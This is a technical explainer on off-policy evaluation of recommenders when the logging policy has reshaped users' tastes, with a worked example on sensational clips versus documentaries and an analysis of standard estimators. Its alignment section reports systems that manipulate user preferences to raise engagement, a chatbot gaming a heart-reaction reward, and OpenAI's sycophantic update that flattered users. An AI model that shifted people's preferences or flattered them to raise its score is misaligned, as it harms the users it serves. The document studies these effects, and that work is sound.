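# Off-policy evaluation from interaction logs when the logging policy shaped the users

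## Logs, policies and the question of what would have happened

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how well a decision-making system would perform from records of what happened while a different system was running. Its best-known use is in recommender systems, the software that picks articles, videos, songs or advertisements for each user of a website or app. The usual methods assume that people respond to an item in the same way whichever system they have been using. This is close to true over an afternoon but may not be over a year, because a recommender can change what its users like and what they have learned to ignore. In that case, the records describe people whom the old system helped to shape.

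### What a log holds, and what is missing from it

An interaction log has an entry for each choice the system makes. A complete entry has four parts: the information the system had at that moment about the user (past clicks, age, time of day), the item it showed, the probability with which it picked that item, called the propensity, and what the user did next. A policy is the rule, usually partly random, that the system uses to choose what to show. If a policy always shows the item with the highest predicted score, that item has a propensity of one and every other item has a propensity of zero. If it picks at random, with equal probability, from the ten highest-scoring items, each of them has a propensity of one in ten.

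The front page of Yahoo in 2009 is a convenient case because the policy was simple. Human editors kept a pool of about twenty news articles at any moment, and software chose which one to feature in the most prominent position. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used ten days of visits, about 40 million entries, from a group of users for whom the software picked the featured article at random. Each entry contained some facts about the visitor, the article on display and whether the visitor clicked. The propensity was roughly one in twenty throughout.

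Suppose an engineer wants to know the click rate of a new rule, such as one that features whatever is most popular among people of the visitor's age and sex. If the new rule would have featured the football story but the visitor saw the budget story, nobody knows whether she would have clicked on the football story, because the log only records her response to the item she was shown. An image classifier is much easier to test because every test picture comes with its right answer.

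Off-policy evaluation is an attempt to fill that gap. The logging policy is the one that ran while the log accumulated, and the target policy is the candidate whose value (usually the average response per visit) is to be estimated without deploying it. Li and colleagues went through the log one visit at a time, kept the visits where the target policy would have featured the article the visitor saw, and discarded the rest. With twenty articles, this discards about nineteen visits in twenty, but the remaining visits are a fair sample of what the target policy would have encountered. They then tested the method on a policy that Yahoo was running live over the same ten days, and the click rate estimated from the log was very close to the live rate on every day.

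It worked because the random policy sometimes showed every article. This condition, called overlap, requires the logging policy to sometimes take any action the target policy would take. If it never features a football story, we can't estimate from its logs how a football-heavy policy would perform, however many entries there are. The condition is slightly weaker when we only want to compare two policies. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) requires the logging policy to cover only the actions that the two policies choose with different probabilities, since the others cancel out. Overlap is also a matter of degree. In a simulation with 10,000 items, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, evaluated a target policy that showed only the ten best. A thousand entries from a logging policy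 concentrated on promising items were as informative as 100,000 entries from a policy that chose evenly among all items.

Firms eventually test new policies live, but this takes engineering work and exposes users to a system that may be worse than the one they have. Online measures also vary from week to week, which makes live comparisons hard to repeat. Douglas and colleagues, one of whom works at Spotify, illustrate the usual routine with a streaming service whose home page has one prominent slot for a playlist, podcast or audiobook. The firm continually revises its recommender and evaluates candidates on historical logs before testing any of them live. It can use one log to evaluate many candidates.

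### Where the assumption gives way

A small problem with this picture had already appeared at Yahoo. Under the live policy, the winning article usually stayed in place for a while, so returning visitors saw the same story repeatedly. Visitors in the random group mostly saw a different story each time. Li and colleagues thought people were probably less likely to click on a story they had already passed over. If so, a visitor's response to the same article on the same page would depend on which policy had chosen the stories they saw earlier. They dealt with this by counting consecutive views of one article as a single visit. That correction suits an effect that lasts as long as one news story, but it has no obvious counterpart for a change of taste that builds up over months.

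Recent papers state the assumption openly. Douglas and colleagues assume that users and their circumstances are drawn from a fixed distribution, and that the response on each occasion depends only on the item shown on that occasion. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design* assumes that the distribution of responses, for a given context and action, is the same in the historical data as in the later experiment. These simplifications are reasonable for a single slot on a home page, but they treat each recommendation as a separate event. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in their survey, *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, that this can give inaccurate results when actions affect one another over time.

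User state, which carries those consequences, is everything about a user that affects future responses, including tastes that no log records. If the facts in each entry omit user state, the assumption fails because the response to an item depends on items shown earlier. Adding user state to those facts doesn't rescue the assumption, since the policy alters the mix of user states and users therefore no longer arrive from a fixed distribution.

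Some changes in user state over the course of a log would have happened whatever the policy showed. These changes are called passive drift. For example, a woman who becomes pregnant starts opening articles about prams, and would have done so on any news site. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) lists pregnancy, changes of income and the seasons among the ordinary causes. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts* (2018) gives a slower example, in which a young fan of romance or action films moves towards drama with age.

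Induced shift is a change in a user's state caused by what the policy showed them. For example, someone clicks on a few search advertisements, lands on a useless page each time, and stops looking at advertisements. With better advertisements, the same person would still be clicking. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that groups of Google search users who had seen advertisements of different quality still differed measurably in their willingness to click once every group received the same treatment. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports from a randomized experiment on X in 2023 that a recommender can also shift political opinions.

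Users' behavior often changes partly because of the logging policy and partly for reasons that would have applied under any policy. Suppose a new father looks up infant sleep because his baby won't sleep. In response, the feed shows him a run of alarming videos about infant illness, and a month later he is checking for new ones every night. He would have become interested in babies under any policy, but this policy caused the nightly checking. The log combines both changes into a single rise in parenting videos watched.

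Passive drift and induced shift need different remedies. A newer log helps with passive drift because the old entries are out of date. If the same policy collected the newer log, however, it does not remove induced shift and may make the problem worse, since the newest entries come from the users who have been exposed to that policy longest. Telling the two apart requires knowing how users would have changed without a policy's influence, but every feed has some policy behind it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose using the shift that would occur under a recommender that shows items at random, which they call "natural" shift, as a substitute. This is a workable baseline for a simulation, although a random feed is also a policy and presumably has effects of its own.

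### The loop from policy to user to log to next policy

Firms use logs to train policies as well as to evaluate them, which creates a feedback loop. A policy determines what people see. People respond, and some of them change. The log records the responses, and engineers fit the next policy to the log. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the feedback loop as one in which choices determine the training data and the system's outputs influence later choices. This can give an incumbent policy an unearned advantage, because if users have grown used to what it serves, a log of their behaviour may favour candidates that serve more of the same.

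Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm, retraining the recommender at intervals. When they compared simulated populations at the end of the run, heavier reliance on recommendations could appear to make each person's consumption more varied. When they held reliance fixed and followed one population over time, variety fell with every recommender they tried. The simulated users follow choice rules that the researchers wrote, so the result is weak evidence about real shoppers, but it is decent evidence that comparing populations at one point in time and following one population over time can lead to opposite conclusions about the same loop.

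A field experiment shows how hard it can be to tell which part of the loop has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a week-long campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these clips' ranking scores for a random group of users, and stopped for each user once one clip had appeared. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

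Luo and colleagues offer another explanation for what looks like an induced shift. In their account, some viewers had liked celebrity videos all along, but the recommender had rarely shown them any. The campaign produced a burst of responses to celebrity content, and the recommender updated on them and changed the feeds. The evidence is that related categories took up more of the feeds afterwards, and that the response varied with how much of this content users had seen before. Randomization alone can't establish whether the users' tastes changed, because the platform kept adapting every user's feed throughout. A lasting change in behaviour can therefore come from a change in the user's tastes or in the system's estimate of those tastes, and a log of clicks may look much the same in either case.

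The loop can also be fast. In 2026, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor described a cycle of about five hours in which it collects user interactions with the current model, turns them into reward signals, updates the model, runs its tests and deploys the result.

### When the score comes from behaviour

The loop creates a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences. Many systems learn from a reward that their developers infer from behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time or a thumbs-up. A policy can raise that reward just as much by moving people towards tastes that are easier to serve as by serving their existing tastes better. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some tastes may be easier to serve because more content matches them, or because they are strong tastes that bring more engagement than mild ones. A system that optimizes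 engagement over a long horizon has an incentive to shift tastes this way, even if nobody intends it. In their simulations, even a system that optimized only one step ahead pushed users in the same direction, though less far.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a second paper with the same lead author, illustrates the problem with a toy example. Bob dislikes conspiracy content, and at each step the system can either push it on him or leave him alone. He rates the first push at minus 100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further push at plus 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, pushing every time maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at each step. The numbers are invented, and the example shows that the incentive exists without estimating how often real systems act on it. According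 to the 2022 paper, the extent of such influence in practice had yet to be measured.

Feeds and advertising are the familiar settings for off-policy evaluation. Logs from notifications and from assistants that speak up unprompted have a further gap, because they don't show whether help would have been welcome when the system stayed silent. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding such a system for each acceptance favours moments when accepting is easy and may lead it to pass over people who needed help.

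Chat assistants now also belong on the list. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million logged examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a reply would get a heart reaction, which happens for about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates in live tests. The team then used the same model as a reward for training the chatbot. The most strongly optimized version earned 28% more hearts. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, apparently because people tend to leave a heart when a conversation is ending.

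OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that reached users. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, among several other changes. Offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the small live test seemed to like the model, so the company launched it despite the doubts of some expert testers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after launch. In both cases a behavioural score rose for a bad reason, and at OpenAI the usual checks before launch missed the problem, but neither case is evidence that users had changed. A slow change in users would raise the same score and be harder to notice, because by then the replies would be what people wanted.

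Overlap is a serious difficulty for chat assistants, because a new model writes replies that the old one would rarely have produced. Since a candidate has no log of its own before launch, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) runs it on fixed prompts and checks the resulting score against later live tests, much as Meta does. Ordinary off-policy evaluation is still possible when the policy chooses among fewer options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to a coaching assistant that decides at each turn which tool and which conversational style to use. The researchers had to estimate the propensities with a fitted model, and the pilot log held only 23 sessions. They treat each turn as a separate decision and do not claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run value.

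## Deciding which quantity to estimate

Before choosing an estimator, an evaluator has to decide what "the value of the new policy" means. It could mean the policy's average reward next week, next year, or among people who have never used the service. These quantities are much the same if users respond to an item in the same way whatever they saw before. They differ when a policy can change its users, and a candidate policy can then be better than the alternative by one measure and worse by another.

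*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the usual definition of a policy's value, which is the expected sum of its discounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, given a starting distribution of user states. To apply this definition, an evaluator must choose which users to start with, how many steps to count and how much less later rewards should count.

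### A worked example

Suppose a video service shows each user one kind of item per week, either sensational clips (S) or documentaries (D). Each user is either neutral or habituated to sensational material. The log records what users saw and whether they clicked, but not which state they were in.

| User state | Chance of clicking S | Chance of clicking D | Effect of a week of S | Effect of a week of D |
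|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.6 | Becomes habituated with probability 0.3 | None |
| Habituated | 0.5 | 0.1 | None | Returns to neutral with probability 0.2 |

Each week, the logging policy shows S with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1. In an average week, 27% of neutral users become habituated (0.9 × 0.3) and 2% of habituated users return to neutral (0.1 × 0.2). The shares stop changing when equal numbers of users move in each direction, which happens when 27/29 of users (93.1%) are habituated. We assume the logging policy has run long enough to reach these shares, where it averages 0.463 clicks per user per week.

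*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies systems of this kind, in which the next state of a population depends on its current state and on the model in use. In the paper, a fixed point is a population that the model leaves unchanged. If the population's response is mild enough, running one model for long enough brings any starting population to the same fixed point. At the logging policy's fixed point, 93.1% of users are habituated. Everyone ends up habituated under "always S" and neutral under "always D".

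The target policy is "always D", and the main alternative is "always S", which earns 0.50 every week from any mix of users.

### Four values for one policy

V(t; π, b) is the average number of clicks per user in week t if policy π replaces the logging policy in week 0, starting with the user population b that the logging policy shaped.

Next week's value for today's users is V(0; π, b). For always D it is 0.6 × 2/29 + 0.1 × 27/29, or 0.134. This is the new policy's performance on the old policy's population. In a survey of performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later encounter, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, write the same idea as a function of two models, the one under evaluation and the one that shaped the data. It is the right quantity for a change that will last a few days. For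 a permanent change it can be badly misleading, because a fifth of the remaining habituated users return to neutral every week. The click rate in week t is

V(t; D, b) = 0.6 − 0.5 × (27/29) × 0.8ᵗ,

which gives 0.228 in week 1 and passes 0.50 in week 7.

Cumulative value over a stated horizon of T weeks is the sum V(0; π, b) + V(1; π, b) + … + V(T − 1; π, b). By week 7, always D is so many clicks behind always S that its total does not overtake until after 24 weeks.

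| Weeks counted | Total clicks per user, always D | Total clicks per user, always S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 5.03 | 6.00 |
| 23 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 24 | 12.08 | 12.00 |
| 52 | 28.87 | 26.00 |

Which policy is better therefore depends on the horizon. After 13 weeks, a typical business quarter, always D is well ahead on the weekly rate (0.568) but still behind on the total (5.60 against 6.50). Two analysts with the same correct numbers could therefore recommend different policies.

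In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) define their target as the expected total return over the next L episodes, given the history that has actually occurred. They illustrate it with a robot that earns 10 for a day of running and 8 for a day of walking. Running wears out the motors and lowers the later returns from both, so walking is better over many days even though running is better on any single day. Conditioning on the actual history matters because nobody can reset the motors, or the users, to an earlier condition.

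A discount factor often replaces an explicit horizon and can hide how far ahead the evaluation looks. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (Liao, Klasnja and Murphy, 2019) points out that with a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37 and one 200 steps away about 0.13. In the worked example, always S wins if the weekly discount factor is below about 0.948 and always D wins if it is above, so an analyst who picks 0.9 out of habit will favor the sensational clips.

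The long-run level is the limit of the average weekly value, (1/T) × [V(0; π, b) + … + V(T − 1; π, b)], as T grows. For always D, it is 0.60. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the off-policy evaluation problem in terms of a long-run average, and Liao and colleagues prefer such an average for a phone-based programme that suggests physical activity up to five times a day. They wanted to use a 42-day study to predict average step counts over a year, and thought steps in the distant future mattered as much as early ones, especially since people may get used to the suggestions or tire of them.

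The long-run level is convenient because it often doesn't depend on where users start. Liao and colleagues show that it is enough for the policy to be able to eventually take a user from any state to any other. This condition fails if, for example, some users leave for good. Even when the starting point doesn't affect the long-run level, it affects how long users take to approach it. During the transition to always D, users make about 2.33 fewer clicks each than they would at the long-run rate, so the average over a full year is 0.555 rather than 0.60. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that drivers may settle into new routes within hours of a change to their navigation software, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new credit model. A firm that replaces its recommender every few months may never observe the long-run level of any version.

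Changing the recommendation policy does not always cause an initial loss. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) simulates a platform for one-off jobs that switches from a greedy recommendation rule to an alternative. The average rate of finding jobs exceeded the old rule's almost immediately, then gradually approached its long-run level. The number of new favourites fell quickly and settled well below its old level after about 25 rounds. An evaluator who measured only new favourites would therefore have rejected the switch, even though it helped people find work.

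The value for people who never met the old policy is V(t; π, n), where n is a population of newcomers. If newcomers arrive neutral, always D earns 0.60 from them immediately and keeps earning it. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, make this choice of population explicit by allowing the starting population of interest to differ from the one in the experiment. The choice matters most for a service that is growing or has high turnover. In the worked example, always D would win in its first week if newcomers made up more than 78.5% of the users. But assuming that all newcomers arrive neutral would be optimistic, because real ones have probably spent years on other feeds.

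### What the policy is compared with, and how it runs

A launch decision depends on the difference between two policies' values. Against the logging policy, which earns 0.463 a week, always D takes the lead on total clicks after 17 weeks rather than 24. Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, define the effect at time t as the outcome with everyone under the new policy minus the outcome with everyone under the old one. Their long-term effect is this difference once behaviour has settled, at a date that the analyst must fix in advance. In their example, an auction platform raises its minimum price, and revenue may rise at first and then fall below its old level as bidders adapt or leave.

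The choice of quantity also depends on how long the treatment lasts. Tran and colleagues distinguish a permanent treatment from one that stops after a set number of periods. If the service shows documentaries for four weeks and then switches to always S, it loses 0.97 clicks per user relative to showing S throughout. It never recovers them, because S gets as many clicks from neutral users as from habituated ones. The service gets the eventual gain from always D only if it keeps showing documentaries.

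How many people receive the policy also matters. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), both at the gaming platform Roblox, define the target as the difference between two fully adapted platforms, each running one of the policies for everybody. A test on a small group measures the new policy on a platform where creators, popular items and training data still reflect the old one. They report that a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before either of its two launches, but that analyses after each launch found a gain. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format. The paper gives no effect sizes, and comparisons made after a launch are open to other explanations, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The worked example avoids the problem by assuming that users do not affect one another.

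The size of the reversal in the example is not typical either. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts, who mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and long run. They named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and replacing sensational clips with documentaries is such a change. The workshop's standard problem was to predict the effect of a new ranking algorithm on daily active users six months later, which is a level at a fixed date rather than a total.

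### Whose preferences count

All the values so far count a click the same whoever makes it. Neutral and habituated users both click S half the time, so a service that shows only S could turn an entirely neutral population into an entirely habituated one while its click rate stayed at 0.50 every week. The users would lose their taste for documentaries, but this would be visible only if the service showed them some. Carroll and colleagues (2022) make the general point that engagement measures don't account for the value of a change in preferences. A system could completely replace a person's tastes and still score well, provided the person stayed engaged.

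An evaluator could instead score each item by the preferences a user has now, had at the start, or would have had without the policy. To compare these options in the worked example, we can use the click probability in each state to measure how much a person in that state values the item. This measure is crude, since people click on things they regret, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Preferences used for scoring | Always D in week 0 | Always D in the long run | Always S |
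|---|---|---|---|
| Current ones | 0.134 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Those at the switch | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.50 |
| Those on joining, if all users joined neutral | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Those under a feed that shows S and D equally often from the switch onwards | 0.134 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The argument for using current preferences is that the person watching the video is the one who has the experience, and clicks measure their response directly. The objection is that, in the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, the evaluator would record his conversion as an improvement.

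Scoring by initial preferences seems to remove that incentive, because the tastes a policy creates no longer count, but it has a serious drawback that Carroll and colleagues (2024) call lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what a man named Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns, and it keeps encouraging them even though he would have come to question them. The worked example shows lock-in clearly if "initial" means the date of the switch. Always D then stays at 0.134 forever and always S wins at every horizon, because the old policy habituated the users and their habituated tastes count against its replacement. If "initial" means the day each user joined, always D wins from the first week.

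A system that ignores later preferences can still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that scores outcomes by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

The remaining option is to use the preferences people would have had without the policy. People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, so it would be odd to score the new father's recommendations by the tastes he had before the birth. But no one observes these counterfactual preferences, so the evaluator has to choose a baseline and model it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, holds that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental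 context.

The choice of baseline can also decide which policy wins. The random feed that Carroll and colleagues use approximates their ideal, a person with access to all content and the capacity to take it in. In the worked example, a feed that shows S and D equally often leaves 60% of users habituated in the long run. Judged by the tastes users have under that feed, always D is worth 0.30 and loses to always S. If the baseline is instead no feed, the evaluator must also specify what happens to a habituated user in a week without the service. If such users drift back to neutral, always D eventually scores 0.60 and wins. A policy also gets no credit for improving on a baseline of either kind, so these baselines are poorly suited to a tutor or a therapy assistant, whose purpose is to change people.

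Knowing why a taste changed would help us decide how much the new preference should count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes that come from learning or reflection, which leave a person's preferences better informed, from changes of value, which leave them merely different. Habituated users' current preferences deserve to count if those users have found out that this service's documentaries are dull. The case for counting them is much weaker if the users have lost the patience for anything longer than a minute. The click rate on D is 0.1 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which change occurred.

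Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing the preferences and found that each one either permitted influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be of much use. Their most cautious rule accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences a person could come to have. If always S is treated as inaction in the worked example, this rule rejects every policy that ever shows a documentary, because any such policy is worse than always S under habituated preferences.

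Logged data cannot settle this choice. It is sensible to compute each policy's value under two or three scoring rules. If the same policy scores highest under all of them, the disagreement about preferences doesn't affect the launch decision. If not, the firm has to judge what is in its users' interests, which a better estimator cannot determine.

### What to write down before opening the log

An evaluator who leaves these choices until the estimates are in can pick the ones that suit the favoured candidate, and in the worked example moving the horizon from 23 weeks to 24 would be enough. The written target should cover:

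- the target policy, the policy it is up against, and whether either will go on retraining;
- the starting users, including the expected share of newcomers and the state in which they arrive;
- the share of users who will receive the policy, and for how long;
- the outcome, the period over which it counts, any discount factor, and whether the target is a total or a level at a given date;
- the preferences that give the outcome its value, with a date if they are initial ones and a baseline if they are hypothetical.

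For the worked example, one complete entry would be the difference in total clicks per user if everyone received always D rather than always S for 52 weeks. The entry would also specify that clicks are undiscounted and valued by current preferences, that the population is as the logging policy left it, with no newcomers, and that neither policy retrains. The true answer is a gain of 2.87 clicks per user.

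## Why the standard estimators give the wrong answer

Standard off-policy evaluation methods treat each log entry as a separate event. Inverse propensity weighting counts some recorded responses more heavily than others, the direct method predicts the missing responses with a model, and the doubly robust estimator combines the two. All three correct for how often the logging policy chose each item, but not for how those choices affected the users. In the worked example, they estimate that the "always D" policy gets about 0.134 clicks a week, although its long-run level is 0.60.

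### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose the logging policy shows documentaries a tenth of the time and the target policy would always show them. Documentary entries are then ten times too rare in the log, so the evaluator counts each one ten times and gives the other entries no weight. This multiplier, called the importance weight, is the target policy's probability of showing the item divided by the logging policy's. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces this weighting method to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson.

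Write x for the facts the log records about a user, a for the item, r for the response, μ for the logging policy and π for the target policy. With n entries, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ.

As before, b is the population that the logging policy shaped. Let p(x; b) be the share of its users with recorded facts x, and q(x, a; b) the average response of those users to item a. The expected contribution of one entry is

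Σₓ p(x; b) Σₐ μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × q(x, a; b) = Σₓ p(x; b) Σₐ π(a | x) × q(x, a; b).

The μ terms cancel under the overlap condition, which requires μ to be positive wherever π is. An average of n entries has the same expectation as a single entry, so the estimator is unbiased for the expression on the right.

That expression is V(0; π, b), the target policy's value next week for today's users. Let c be the user population after the target policy has run for a while. To read the expression as the policy's value at any later date, we also need p(x; b) = p(x; c) and q(x, a; b) = q(x, a; c), meaning that the same mix of users turns up and that they respond to each item in the same way under both policies. Neither equality follows from the algebra.

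Papers usually take this step in their definitions, as Douglas and colleagues do. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) makes the same assumptions but contrasts its setting with medicine, where a treatment typically has a long-term effect on the patient's state.

The second equality can fail even if people in a given state always react in the same way. If u is the part of user state that the log leaves out, then

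q(x, a; b) = Σᵤ P(u | x; b) × q(x, u, a).

The last factor may be stable even though the mix of states, P(u | x; b), depends on the policy. In the worked example, the policy changes only this mix, which accounts for the entire difference between the average of 0.134 in the logging policy's population and 0.60 in always D's population.

### The direct method

The direct method, a model-based estimator, starts by fitting a response model m(x, a) to the log. The evaluator then goes through the logged users, predicts how each would respond to the items the target policy would choose, and averages the predictions:

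(1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × m(xᵢ, a).

If the model is exactly right about the logged users, m(x, a) equals q(x, a; b) and the expected result is again Σₓ p(x; b) Σₐ π(a | x) × q(x, a; b). We are again assuming that the target policy would meet the same users and responses as those in the log.

This method needs no propensities and usually has much less variance, because it has no large weights. However, the model may predict poorly for the items that the evaluated policy would show. If nine-tenths of the log is sensational clips, the model is fitted mostly to responses to those clips, which is of little use for evaluating a policy that shows documentaries.

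### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them. Let e(a | x) be the propensity that the evaluator uses, which may differ from the true μ(a | x). The estimate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × m(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × [rᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give a short proof of double robustness. Let Δ = m − q be the model's error and δ = 1 − μ/e the relative error in the propensity. For a given user and item, the first term contributes π × (q + Δ) on average. The correction contributes π × (μ/e) × (q − m), which equals −π × (1 − δ) × Δ. The sum is π × (q + δΔ), so the bias is the average of δΔ over the target policy's choices. The bias is zero if either the model or the propensity is right, and small if both are nearly right.

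The doubly robust estimator applies the weights only to the model's errors, so its estimates usually vary less than those from plain inverse propensity weighting. Dudík, Langford and Li checked this on nine public datasets where they knew the correct answer. Both weighted estimators were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had lower variance. The direct method had a much larger bias because its linear model fitted poorly.

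The estimator protects against only two errors. Δ measures how far the model is from the logged users' responses, and δ measures how far the assumed propensity is from the policy that ran. If both are zero, the estimator returns V(0; π, b) exactly. The formula has no term for the difference between population b and the population the target policy would create.

### All three on the same log

Without chance variation, one week of the worked example has 2,000 neutral users and 27,000 habituated users. The logging policy shows documentaries (D) to 200 neutral users, who click 120 times, and to 2,700 habituated users, who click 270 times. The other 26,100 users see sensational clips (S) and click 13,050 times. The log doesn't record taste, so the evaluator sees only 390 clicks from 2,900 showings of D and 13,050 clicks from 26,100 showings of S.

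| Method | Calculation for always D | Always D | Always S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 390 × 10 / 29,000 | 0.134 | 0.50 |
| Direct method | 390 / 2,900, predicted for every user | 0.134 | 0.50 |
| Doubly robust | The same prediction plus a correction of zero | 0.134 | 0.50 |
| True value in week 0 | | 0.134 | 0.50 |
| True long-run level | | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Analysts often run several estimators and trust the results more when they agree. Agreement is some evidence that the propensities and the response model are sound, because an error in one of them would usually make the estimates differ. But it is no evidence about induced shift, because all three methods average the logged users' responses over the logged users and would agree here however much the target policy changed people.

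The doubly robust estimator can even undo a correct answer. Suppose an analyst knows from another source that documentaries eventually reach a click rate of 0.60 and puts that figure into the response model. The model then predicts 1,740 clicks from the 2,900 documentary entries, but the log records only 390. The correction is 10 × (390 − 1,740) / 29,000, or −0.466, which brings the estimate back to 0.134. With a wrong guess of 0.30, the correction is −0.166 and the estimate is again 0.134.

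Recording users' taste would not change these results, because averaging separate predictions for neutral and habituated users over the logged mix still gives 0.134. It would help only in estimating a different target, such as the value for newcomers.

The estimates also depend on which policy produced the log. If a policy that showed documentaries 90% of the time had run until its population settled, only a seventh of users would be habituated. The same three methods would then give 0.53 for always D and 0.50 for always S, reversing the ranking. Importance weights correct for the logging policy's influence on which items appear in the log, but not for its influence on the users.

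### Repairs that leave the error in place

More data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 29,000 entries, a 95% confidence interval for always D under inverse propensity weighting runs from about 0.121 to 0.148. With 2.9 million, it runs from 0.133 to 0.136. The true long-run level is far outside both intervals, which don't reflect this error because they measure only chance variation.

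Complete data would not help either. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) notes that even an ideal offline evaluation, with complete or unbiased data, may miss feedback loops and long-term satisfaction. If the log in the example held every user's response to both items that week, the averages would still be 0.134 and 0.50.

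More accurate propensities correct errors in the weights, but they don't correct for the logging policy's effect on users. An evaluator who believed that the logging policy showed documentaries 20% of the time, when the true figure was 10%, would halve the weights and get an estimate of 0.067. Using the true figure restores the estimate to 0.134, and the propensity can't be made any more accurate.

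Large weights make estimates unstable, so evaluators often cap, or "clip," them. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, note that such transformations reduce variance but add bias. With a cap of 5, the estimate for always D falls to 0.067, even further from 0.60. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries, another common way to stabilize the estimate, leaves the estimate at 0.134.

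A penalty for weak overlap also works against the better policy here. In *CASP*, Chapagain (2026) proposes choosing among recommenders by the doubly robust estimate minus a multiple of the average squared importance weight. This sensibly guards against policies that look good because of a few heavily weighted entries. In the example, however, the average squared weight is 10 for always D and 1.1 for always S, so any such penalty favors what the incumbent already shows and widens the lead of S.

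Methods for drifting data come closer to the problem. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, point out that conventional estimators measure what a policy would have earned in the past and use that as a forecast. Their method gives weight to past entries that share a feature with the target date, such as day of the week or season, and uses a response model for whatever that feature doesn't explain. This suits passive drift that repeats, but no day in the example's log has a mostly neutral population, so the log has no suitable entries to reweight.

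Extrapolating a trend fails for a related reason. If we estimate the value of always D separately for each past week, we get 0.134 every time and would forecast 0.134 again. Chandak and colleagues explain the mistake with their robot. If it has mostly been running, the trend in its past returns from walking reflects the wear that running puts on the motors. To evaluate a switch to walking, we need the trend that would follow the switch.

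### Why a short live test would agree

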